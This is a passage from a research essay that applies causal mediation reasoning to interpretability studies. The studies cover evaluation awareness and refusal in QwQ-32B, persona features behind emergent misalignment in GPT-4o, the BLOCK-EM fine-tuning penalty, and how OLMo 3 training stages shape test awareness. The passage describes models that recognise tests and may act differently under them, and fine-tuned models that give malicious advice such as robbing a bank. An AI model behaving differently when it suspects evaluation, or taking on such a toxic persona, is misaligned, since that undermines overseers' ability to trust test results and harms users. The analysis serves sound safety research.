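Refusal doesn't closely follow written awareness. Fixing 10,000 neurons reduced written awareness on the harmful tasks from 14.0% to 1.5% and refusal from 31.0% to 22.3%. When Feng and colleagues instead steered the model away from an awareness direction, refusal fell almost as far, to 23.1%, but written awareness fell only to 11.0%. Fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced written awareness but barely reduced refusal.

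The neuron intervention also changes more than its target. Fixing a neuron at its average preserves its mean output on unsuspicious text but removes all variation, so a neuron that responds both to thoughts about being tested and to the word "explosives" stops responding to either. The selection method could easily pick such neurons, because a sentence that suspects a test may go on to consider how to respond. Only 3 of the 147 sentences used for QwQ-32B explicitly mentioned refusing, but milder reactions may have been common.

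### Refusal without written suspicion

To test whether the missing text explained the drop in refusal, Feng and colleagues ran 440 harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark three times each with and without the intervention. They then kept only the pairs of rollouts in which the model's text expressed no suspicion in either condition, which left 1,208 of the 1,320 pairs.

With 30,000 neurons fixed, refusal in these pairs fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% under the random control. These pairs contained no written suspicion, so removing it cannot explain the fall. The neurons must also affect refusal in some other way.

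Statisticians call a group like this a principal stratum. It contains the cases whose mediator would take a particular pair of values, one with the treatment and one without. Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring helps pupils who would not study at home with or without a tutor. Any benefit to them must come through something other than home study. Suppose also that tutoring never stops a pupil from studying at home, which leaves three groups.

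| Group | Share of pupils | Average score without a tutor | Average score with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never studies at home | 40% | 45 | 48 |
| Studies only with a tutor | 30% | 55 | 62 |
| Always studies at home | 30% | 65 | 68 |

Tutoring adds 3 points for pupils who never study at home, but the school cannot identify all of them. Tutored pupils who do not study must belong to this group, and they average 48. Untutored pupils who do not study come from the first two groups, and they average 49.3. A researcher who compared these two sets of pupils would conclude that tutoring had lowered scores by 1.3 points.

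The school cannot separate the two groups of untutored pupils because it sees each pupil in only one condition. Feng and colleagues ran every question in both conditions, so they could select questions based on both results.

But random sampling makes membership of the group uncertain, because a question may arouse written suspicion in one rollout and not in the next. Feng and colleagues chose the questions for the absence of suspicion, yet 5 to 9% of the rollouts on these questions contained it under the random control, compared with about 8% of all untreated rollouts. The selection therefore mostly picked out rollouts that happened not to mention a test, and hardly any questions that could never arouse suspicion.

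This probably makes the measured effect too small. The intervention removes nearly all written suspicion, so the selection mainly excludes untreated rollouts. Among rollouts of the same question, those without written suspicion tend to refuse less often. A fresh set of untreated rollouts on the selected questions would probably refuse more than 56.5% of the time, which would make the fall larger.

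The comparison with the random control has a smaller bias in the other direction. If the control rollouts with written suspicion refused 20 points more often than the others, they would raise the control's average by 1 to 2 points. The gap of 8.1 points would then shrink to between 6 and 7, which is still substantial.

Running each question many times would define the group better. If the model expressed no written suspicion in 100 rollouts of a question, the true rate of written suspicion for that question would probably be below 3%. Fixing the random seed helps less, because two runs continue from different text as soon as one token differs.

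### Preserving the refusal component

The other routes could include unwritten awareness or a direct push towards refusal. To separate these, Feng and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each layer. They averaged the activations at the end of prompts that QwQ-32B refused at least 80% of the time, did the same for prompts that it complied with at least 80% of the time, and took the difference between the two averages.

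They then repeated the intervention without letting it change the block's output along this direction. Let o be the block's original output, Δ the change that fixing the neurons makes to it, and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The new output is

u = o + Δ − (r·Δ)r

where r·Δ is the size of the change along r. For example, suppose the output consists of two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for everything else, and fixing the neurons changes them by −3 and −4. The adjusted intervention adds 3 back to the first number and changes only the second.

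The neurons seem to write to this direction. Their output weights were 4.1 to 6.5 times as likely as those of random neurons to be strongly aligned with it. But this involves only 111 of the top 30,000 neurons.

To divide up the fall in refusal, Feng and colleagues compared three conditions on SorryBench:

- A, no intervention;
- B, the selected neurons fixed;
- C, the selected neurons fixed but the refusal component preserved.

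They attributed the change from C to B to the refusal component. They attributed the change from A to C to the text if the rollout in A contained written suspicion, and otherwise to unwritten awareness or other internal changes. The brackets in the table contain 95% intervals.

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal (points) | Written text | Other internal changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
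| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

### What the text share measures

The text share is small partly because written suspicion appears in only 8% of rollouts on this benchmark, which limits its effect on the overall refusal rate. With 10,000 neurons fixed and the refusal component preserved, refusal fell by about 3 points in rollouts that had contained written suspicion and about 2 points in the others. With 20,000 fixed, it fell by about 6 and 5 points. Refusal fell by a similar amount whether or not there was any text to remove, which is better evidence than the text share that the text matters little.

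Feng and colleagues describe the text share as an upper bound, because the intervention also weakens unwritten awareness in those rollouts. The share is an upper bound only if the intervention's other changes lower refusal too. If removing the text lowered refusal by 8 points in the suspicious rollouts and another change raised it by 3, the net fall would be 5 points, and the text share would be too low.

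They also describe the middle share as an upper bound on the contribution of unwritten awareness, but resampling can make that share too small. If they had rerun the model with no intervention, it would, on average, have refused slightly less often where the first rollout had contained suspicion, because the chance events that led to a suspicious remark also tended to lead to refusal. It would have refused slightly more often in the other cases.

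If refusal fell by 5 points in the suspicious 8%, this would shift credit for 0.4 points of the fall from other internal changes to the text. With 10,000 neurons, the total fall credited to the text is only about 0.2 points. Repeating the untreated runs, and using one set to classify the questions and another to measure refusal, would remove this problem.

### The missing fourth condition

The refusal share also depends on the order of comparison. The intervention has two parts, so a full experiment has four conditions. The table gives refusal rates with 10,000 neurons fixed.

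| | Rest of the output unchanged | Rest of the output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal component unchanged | 59.7% (A) | 57.3% (C) |
| Refusal component changed | not measured (D) | 54.0% (B) |

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of the refusal component after changing everything else, from C to B. It accounted for 3.3 of the 5.7 points, or about 57%. They could instead have changed the refusal component first and measured the fall from A to D. If refusal in D were 59.0%, the component would account for 0.7 points, or 12%, and the other 2.6 of the 3.3 points would be an interaction. If refusal in D were 55.0%, the component would account for 82%, and the interaction would be negative.

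As in the tutoring example, the share depends on which component the interaction is assigned to. The published split assigns all of it to the refusal component. Running D would require only one more intervention, which changes the block's output only along the refusal direction.

Another of their experiments suggests that the routes may interact. They took 108 rollouts with written suspicion, kept the text up to the end of the first sentence expressing it, and fixed the neurons only from that point on. Refusal fell by at most 2.2 points, compared with 10.1 points on the questions without suspicion. The neurons may therefore matter less once the model has written down its suspicion.

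Feng and colleagues say that refusal was already near its ceiling, so this test cannot distinguish a small direct effect from a lack of room to rise. But a rate of about 95% leaves plenty of room to fall. The model may have settled on refusing by that point, or these requests may be so blatant that it would refuse them anyway. Because the two experiments used different questions, they do not establish how large any interaction is.

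### If the refusal direction is wrong

The split also assumes that r captures only refusal. But r comes from prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it accepts, which also differ in how harmful they are. Blatantly harmful requests look more like tests, so r could also contain some awareness of being tested. Preserving r would then preserve some of that awareness, and the refusal share would be too large. Written suspicion stayed low when Feng and colleagues preserved r, which is some evidence against this, but awareness that the model didn't write down might still have survived.

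A direction that captures too little of refusal would cause the opposite error. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that, in two smaller models, even five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts. Any part of refusal that r misses is counted in the middle share, where it looks like a possible effect of awareness.

Feng and colleagues did not test each layer's direction separately. When they used a single direction from layer 44 throughout, the refusal share at the two larger sizes went from 57% and 48% to 35% and 55%. A useful control would preserve another direction along which the neurons' output changes by a similar amount. If preserving that direction restored as much refusal, the result would have little to do with refusal in particular.

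The measure of unwritten awareness, a probe trained to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, is also uncertain. Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score on prompts by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much. Since fixing the random neurons barely affected refusal, the score may reflect general disturbance as well as awareness.

### Awareness acting through the refusal component

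Even a perfect refusal direction would not show that half of the effect bypasses awareness, because the split measures where the neurons write their output, not what activated them. Suppose a neuron activates because the model recognises a test, and its output pushes the model to refuse. Awareness then affects refusal through the refusal component. If the neuron instead responds to harmful content, whether or not the model suspects a test, the same output does not depend on awareness. Both cases would count towards the 48–57%.

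Feng and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that the same neurons support awareness and refusal. It does not show how much refusal would change if the model stopped recognising tests but still recognised harm. Developers need to know this to predict behaviour outside a test.

An experiment could vary the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the harm in the request constant. The researcher would run the same request with and without a cue that it is part of a test, and record the selected neurons' activations in both runs. She would then rerun the version with the cue, replacing those neurons' activations with the ones recorded without it. The replacement activations would still include any response to the harmful content. Any fall in refusal compared with the original run with the cue would be the total indirect effect of the cue through those neurons.

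Prompts may also change awareness more effectively than steering vectors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to output a marker when it judges that it is being tested, and found that prompts changed the rate of the marker more than steering vectors did. The cue in the prompt would have to avoid mentioning safety or rules, since mentioning them could change refusal directly.

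## Persona features and misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that it can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to those examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asks it for ten ways to make money quickly, it begins its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

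Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced this effect to a few internal features, and to one in particular. In their study, the treatment is the fine-tuning, and the proposed mediator is the change it makes to a feature.

They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong answers about health, law, mathematics and five other subjects had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. They asked each model 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o scored 0%, the insecure-code model about 20%, and models trained on bad advice in four of the subjects 56–71%.

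### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a model's activations are often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied most of Anthropic's awareness directions, re-expresses them as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations at one token, each d is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature at that token. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct h accurately while keeping nearly all z values at zero. The persona study's autoencoder took its input from the middle layer of GPT-4o and had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at any token.

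Researchers name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and a change that matters for behaviour may not correspond to any feature in the dictionary.

### From two million features to ten

Wang and colleagues narrowed down the features as follows.

1. They ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions on the 44 questions, and calculated how much fine-tuning changed each feature's average activation.
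2. They ranked the features by this increase and kept the top 1,000. Feature #10, for example, had the tenth-largest increase.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, they searched for the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.
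5. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour improved.

Feature #10 responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt a persona without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The table shows the effect of adding each feature to the original model, with the fine-tuned models for comparison.

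| Model | Misalignment score | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + toxic persona (#10) | 57% | 54% | 0% |
| + sarcastic advice (#89) | 43% | 76% | 0% |
| + sarcasm and satire (#31) | 38% | 43% | 22% |
| + sarcasm in fiction (#55) | 23% | 78% | 18% |
| + "what not to do" (#340) | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| + each of the other five | 6–9% | 1–18% | 1–5% |
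| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 56–71% | 83–96% | 61–92% |

Subtracting the toxic persona feature from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. It almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model, but not in the model trained on bad legal advice.

### Producing, suppressing and carrying

These results support different claims about the feature. Let T = 1 for the fine-tuned model and T = 0 for the original, and let M be the feature's activation and Y the misalignment score.

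| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The feature can produce misalignment | Y(0, high) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Suppressing it can reduce misalignment | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, low) |
| It carried the effect of fine-tuning | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) |

The experimenter chooses the "high" and "low" values of the feature. In the persona study, these values were set by the limit on incoherent answers, and they may not match the change that fine-tuning made. Only the last comparison returns the feature to its original value, so it is the total indirect effect.

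Suppose a model's misalignment score is 6 × (P + R), where P measures the persona feature and R measures everything else that fine-tuning changes. Both are 0 in the original model. Models A and B have the same score but different values of P and R.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P and R after fine-tuning | 10 and 0 | 1 and 9 |
| Misalignment after fine-tuning | 60% | 60% |
| Original model with 10 added to P | 60% | 60% |
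| Fine-tuned model with 10 subtracted from P | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model with P reset to 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Share of the effect that P carried | 100% | 10% |

Both steering experiments give the same results in A and B. In B, subtracting 10 more than undoes the change in P, pushing P to −9, which cancels R's contribution.

Steering can produce more misalignment than the training it imitates. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, averaged the difference in activations between Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model. They added three times this difference to the original model's activations. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers to more requests than the fine-tuned model did. Because the steering effect is more than 100% of the training effect, it cannot be read as a share of that effect.

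### Evidence that the persona feature carried the effect

Wang and colleagues have other evidence for the third claim. The change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Adding the feature to the original model also improved its predictions of the bad-advice training answers, so training would tend to strengthen the feature. This makes the persona feature a plausible route, but training would also tend to strengthen any other feature that helped predict bad advice.

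In some models, feature #10 rose with little or no misalignment. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the feature increased but the misalignment score was still 0%. After the researchers retrained an insecure-code model on correct health advice, the feature stayed above its original level, although the model's misalignment score was only 0.5%. The feature may have to pass a threshold before behaviour changes, or other changes in the model may also be necessary.

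No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. For example, the toxic persona feature caused no factual errors, while the models trained on bad advice made many. This is weak evidence against the claim that the feature mediates malicious behaviour, because those models could have learned to give wrong answers directly from their training data.

Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active at the token that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. But many of the features that worked in this way produced little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. If the steering matched the changes from training in strength, these features would have a large total indirect effect and a small pure one.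 Most of their contribution would then be mediated interaction, meaning that losing the assistant persona would matter mainly when something else was pushing the model towards malice. Adding the assistant feature's share to the toxic persona's would also be wrong, because removing either change can prevent much of the same misbehaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. They therefore scored each feature by

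−(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

where d is the feature's direction, a the activations on the prompt, ā their average over many prompts, and g the rate at which the model's loss on a given answer changes with its activations. (The loss is lower when the answer is more probable.) A feature that could strongly promote the answer but is no more active than usual scores zero. The 100 features with the highest scores for misaligned over aligned answers included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activation had changed most.

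This comes closer to measuring what a feature did, but it compares the feature with its average level rather than its level before fine-tuning. Replacing ā with the original model's activations on the same text would approximate the total indirect effect. The formula assumes the loss responds linearly, so it would be least reliable for features with strong interactions.

### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent the features from changing. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of 32. Using a procedure much like Wang and colleagues', they chose 20 features that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They describe these features as mediating misalignment, but the selection tests only whether the features can produce and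 suppress it.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × blocking loss

At each token of a training answer, the blocking loss compares the 20 features with their values in a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is the square of any increase in a feature that misalignment normally raises, or of any decrease in one that it normally lowers. Changes in the opposite direction add nothing to the loss. A larger λ makes the block stricter.

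| Fine-tuning on bad financial advice | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 40% | near 0% |
| λ = 1,000 | 21% | near 0% |
| λ = 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

These figures come from 29 questions that the researchers did not use to choose the features. The same features worked when the researchers fine-tuned on other subjects. Across six subjects, λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the bad advice they were supposed to learn 4% less often. Keeping that advice is a demanding test, because the block must allow misbehaviour in one subject and prevent it elsewhere. However, neither measure would reveal a loss of knowledge or reasoning ability.

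The controls suggest that the choice of features matters. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. The penalty also worked less well when the features it kept from rising and those it kept from falling were randomly swapped.

Misalignment fell sharply once the blocked set reached about 13 features, but blocking only the three features added just before that point had little effect. No small subset was responsible, and as with the attention heads in GPT-2, the features' combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

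### Portion eliminated and portion mediated

The blocking experiment estimates the controlled direct effect of fine-tuning, with the features' change held at zero. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so the estimate is the 2.8% of answers that were still misaligned under the strictest block. The other 37.2 points are 93% of the total effect. This 93% is the portion eliminated, which is the share of the total effect that disappears when the mediator is held at a chosen value. The portion mediated is instead the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

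The tutoring example shows how the two can differ. If the school holds everyone's study time at one hour, only 3 of tutoring's 10 points remain, so 70% of its effect disappears. At two hours 45% disappears, and at three hours 20%. The 70% matches the total indirect effect because pupils would study one hour without a tutor. The 20% matches the pure indirect effect, and the 45% matches neither. If tutoring and study time did not interact, all three figures would be the same.

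BLOCK-EM uses the original model's activations as its reference, which correspond to one hour in this example. The portion eliminated could therefore equal the total indirect effect, but only if:

- the block succeeds in holding the features at their original values;
- it changes nothing else directly, unlike the interventions on awareness that also affected refusal;
- the rest of the model learns what it would have learned without the block.

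The last condition is the hardest to meet, because blocking a feature during fine-tuning changes what the model learns. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning produces 40% misalignment, and two features, P and Q, could mediate it.

| How training works | Points removed by resetting P after ordinary training | Points removed by blocking P during training |
|---|---|---|
| P carries everything and has no substitute | 40 | 40 |
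| P carries everything, but Q supplies 32 points if P is blocked | 40 | 8 |
| P carries 10 points and Q 30, but Q develops only after P has risen | 10 | 40 |

Blocking can therefore understate or overstate P's role in the model that ordinary training produces. Developers deciding whether to use the penalty need the last column, because they want to know how the blocked model will behave. They need the middle column to explain an existing model or repair it by editing a feature.

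### Training around the block

Misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, reaching about 32% after two passes through the data with λ = 3,000. The blocking loss stayed near zero, so the 20 features had barely moved in the blocked direction on the training answers.

The researchers considered whether the features had changed meaning, whether later layers had learned to bypass the block, or whether the misalignment now came through other features at or before layer 20. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence against a change in meaning. Misalignment also returned when they froze every layer after 20, so its return did not depend on changes to those layers.

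They then ran the original model on the same text and replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at every token the misaligned model had generated. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. This estimates Y(1, M(0)), with the whole layer-20 state at those tokens as the mediator, so the total indirect effect through that state is the entire 32 points. But almost everything the earlier layers compute passes through this state, so the result does not identify the features responsible.

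Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training most likely shifted to other features. In support of this, a second search of layer 20 turned up features with about 60% of the original set's average steering power. Blocking these together with the original features kept misalignment lower during long training. But the combined set had 100 features instead of 20, and in the researchers' own comparisons after one pass, the number of features mattered more than which model they came from. A control with 100 features chosen without the second search would help show whether the reduction came from the particular features added or from blocking more of them.

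Another, simpler possibility is that the model learned to activate the blocked features only outside financial advice. The penalty covers only the training answers, so it does not guarantee that these features stayed inactive on the 29 test questions. Measuring them on those questions would show whether training had bypassed them.

Even if it had, the original features could still have carried the whole effect in ordinary fine-tuning. When an experimenter removes a head from GPT-2, the weights are fixed, so any backup head must already exist, whereas training can build a substitute after the block is in place. Each pass through the data added about 92 weight updates, and the block pushed those updates towards features that might otherwise have gone unused.

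To find the original route, researchers could fine-tune a model without the block and run it alongside the original model on the same text. At each token, they would reset only the 20 features in the fine-tuned model to their values in the original and let the later layers recompute. If misalignment fell from 40% to 4%, the total indirect effect would be 36 points. They could then do the same with the features from the second search. If resetting those had little effect, they were probably substitutes that training developed because of the block. If it had a large effect, they were part of the original route, and the first set of 20 was incomplete.

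## OLMo 3: crediting a behaviour to a training stage

Fine-tuning a model on bad financial advice takes one short run, which researchers can repeat with and without a block. Commercial post-training is a chain of much longer runs, and outsiders usually see only the final model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for every stage of training.

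The reasoning models in the family, called Think, go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. An outsider can give the same prompts to the model saved after each stage and see when it began to write that it might be in a test. Aranguri and Bloom had already found that such remarks nearly doubled between the 32B versions of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. The only difference between the two models is that Ai2 continued the RLVR run for another 21 days to make OLMo 3.1.

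### Three studies of the same checkpoints

A June 2026 study sampled eight rollouts for each of 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks at a series of 32B checkpoints. Written awareness rose sharply early in SFT, fell sharply at the DPO checkpoint and rose again during RLVR, by a factor of about 1.5 on average and 2 to 2.5 on FORTRESS. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng and colleagues found similar rates after SFT and DPO and a much higher rate after RLVR. In August, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau reported in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that awareness is present in the base model (the model before post-training), grows during SFT and is stable afterwards.

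These results seem to conflict over both DPO and RLVR, but the studies did not measure the same thing.

| | June study | Feng and colleagues | Heidari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 32B | 32B | 7B and 32B |
| Prompts | 444 harmful requests | 440 and 313 harmful requests from two benchmarks | 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark |
| What counts as written awareness | Any remark that considers a test | Clear suspicion of a test, but not of a fictional scenario | Any score above 0 on a scale from 0 to 3 |
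| Internal measure | None | Neurons that respond to remarks about tests | A probe on the activations |

In the August study, "stable" describes the probe, which separated benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations in the base model, did so better after SFT, and changed little after that. The directions extracted after SFT, DPO and RLVR were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Written awareness, which the study also measured, was not stable in the 32B model.

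| Checkpoint | 7B, responses with written awareness | 32B, responses with written awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| RLVR | 3.2% | 6.1% |

All three studies therefore agree that the 32B model wrote about tests more often after RLVR. The probe result is compatible with this, since a model can become more likely to mention a distinction it could already make. The probe's and the judge's scores were also only weakly correlated across prompts, at no more than 0.19 in any model.

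The studies disagree about DPO, but the disagreement may be small. The June study found a sharp fall, while the other two found little change in the 32B model. All three used the same SFT and DPO checkpoints, so the difference must come from the prompts, the judges or the sampling. For example, if DPO mainly removed vague remarks, a judge that counts only clear suspicion would find little change. Heidari and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 in Feng and colleagues' experiments, so they would have missed remarks that came late in a long chain of reasoning. Running all the judges on the same rollouts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

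The base model is also an uncertain starting point. In the June study, about 1.2% of the reasoning from the last pretraining checkpoint mentioned a test, compared with roughly 15% for the released base model. Ai2 trained the checkpoint in two more stages to produce the base model. In a follow-up test, most of the increase appeared in the second stage, which extends the length of text the model can handle. Only 68% of rollouts from the last pretraining checkpoint closed their reasoning properly, so some of the later increase may come from the model learning to write reasoning at all.

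### What a change across a stage measures

The difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is the causal effect of adding this particular DPO run to this particular SFT model. A checkpoint does not change unless someone trains it, so the SFT checkpoint is the model Ai2 would have had without the DPO run. A before-and-after comparison is, by contrast, a poor way to measure the effect of tutoring, because a pupil's scores usually rise over a year even without a tutor.

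This is narrower than the claim that DPO suppresses awareness. The data, the training objective and the learning rate all change from one stage to the next. For this reason, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares the stages of the older OLMo 2, calls its comparisons observational and does not credit any single objective.

It also does not show how the final model would have behaved if an earlier stage had been different, which developers often care about more. To find out, they would have to change that stage and repeat everything after it. This matters most for RLVR, because the model generates its own training text and the updates make rewarded rollouts more likely. If SFT has left the model with almost no remarks about tests, RLVR has few to reinforce. The earlier stage then shapes the rollouts, much as the preschool programme shaped motivation.

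Suppose developers trained four models with the same DPO stage, varying whether the SFT data contained statements about being tested and whether RLVR followed. The table gives invented rates of written awareness of being tested.

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data without test-related statements | 2% | 5% |
| SFT data with test-related statements | 8% | 20% |

RLVR adds 12 points if the SFT data contained the statements and 3 points if it did not. The statements add 6 points without RLVR and 15 with it. The interaction is 20 − 8 − 5 + 2 = 9 points, half of the total increase of 18. RLVR's share of that increase is 67% if we add it last and 17% if we add it first. Measuring the change from one checkpoint to the next assigns the whole interaction to the later stage, which is easy to miss because the changes always sum to the total.

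In this example RLVR multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both rows, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. The claim "RLVR raises awareness 2.5-fold" is therefore true for either kind of SFT data, while "RLVR adds 12 points" is true for only one. The real ratio might also differ between the rows, but we cannot tell because the released Think checkpoints correspond only to the bottom row.

Nobody has published the top row for the 32B model. Ai2 did release 7B models, called RL-Zero, that were trained with RLVR directly from the base model. Measuring written awareness in them would give only a rough idea of what RLVR does without SFT, because they also skipped DPO and trained on different problems. Ai2 has not released the rollouts from the Think models' RLVR stage, so outsiders cannot check whether remarks about tests tended to earn rewards.

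### Evidence that order matters

We should expect interactions between stages, because developers run into them. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), the slides for a July talk, describes two SFT models from work on OLMo 3. Model A was worse than model B before DPO but much better after it. Someone who judged the SFT data by the SFT checkpoints would have wrongly kept model B. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR on the 7B model from both its SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the DPO checkpoint was the better starting point.

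The same preference data can have opposite effects on different models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained with DPO on OLMo 3's 7B preference data. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The problem was a mechanism that spreads work across parts of the network, and DPO improved the model's responses once the developers switched that mechanism off.

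These examples concern ability, but values can depend on order too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents.

A stage may also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Hobbhahn pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 ended training with about as much written awareness as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had trained the two models differently. Removing the stage that produced awareness in one model might therefore have little effect if another stage would produce it instead, just as other features replaced the blocked ones in the financial-advice experiment.

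### Why DPO lowered awareness

The June study also looked for remarks about tests in the training data, using 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets. The SFT answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1, contained such remarks 21% of the time. In the DPO data, the preferred answers contained them 8% of the time and the rejected answers 1.6%. DPO should have raised awareness, because the preferred answers contained more of these remarks than the rejected ones, but awareness fell. The study suggested that this happened because 8% is well below 21%, so the model trained on many preferred answers without a remark.

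That explanation would work for SFT, which moves the model's rate towards that of the answers. DPO has a different objective. For one pair of answers, the loss is

−log σ(β × [change in log-probability of preferred − change in log-probability of rejected])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β is a constant, and each change is relative to the SFT model. Suppose that an answer consists of nothing except a remark or its absence, and that remarks occur independently in the two answers. Pairs where both answers or neither has a remark provide no information. The remark appears only in the preferred answer in 0.08 × 0.984 = 7.9% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.016 × 0.92 = 1.5%. The loss is lowest when

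change in log-odds of a remark = log(7.9/1.5) / β ≈ 1.7/β

This is positive regardless of the SFT model's rate. With β = 1, a model that started at 21% would end at about 59%. Only the gap between preferred and rejected answers matters, so comparing 8% with 21% explains nothing in this model.

Experiments support the point about gaps. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the work behind OLMo 3's preference data, found that pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model. Training an 8B model to prefer a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Geng and Lambert also compare imitation with preference training on school mathematics problems. The 8B model, which started at 76.0%, fell to 70.3% when trained to imitate a 3B model's answers but rose to 81.5% when trained to prefer those answers to a 1B model's.

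Awareness may have fallen because DPO reinforces or weakens whole answers, which differ in many ways besides any remarks about tests. OLMo 3's preferred answers come from a 32B Qwen model and its rejected answers from a 0.6B one, so they probably differ in length, focus and style. If training the model to write more like the larger Qwen also makes it digress less, remarks about tests could become rarer. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The model then moves towards answers that are in neither set.

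DPO can change a trait even when the preference pairs do not contain it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO. The researchers then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint on separate parts of the data. The pairs from the large and small Qwen models produced more sycophancy than pairs that a GPT model had judged. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released checkpoints because only the preference data changed.

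Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, offer a check that takes less compute. In the 7B Instruct model, which answers without a reasoning stage, safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They predicted DPO's changes without any training, by measuring how far the difference in activations between preferred and rejected answers pointed along each value's direction. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Researchers could do the same with a direction for evaluation awareness. If the preference data pointed away from that direction despite the extra remarks, differences between the answers as a whole would be the likely explanation.

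The puzzle may also be partly an artefact of mismatched models and data. The June study measured awareness in the 32B model but examined the datasets for the 7B model, and Ai2 released separate post-training data for the two sizes. The first step should be to repeat the count on the 32B data.

### Many prompts but one training run

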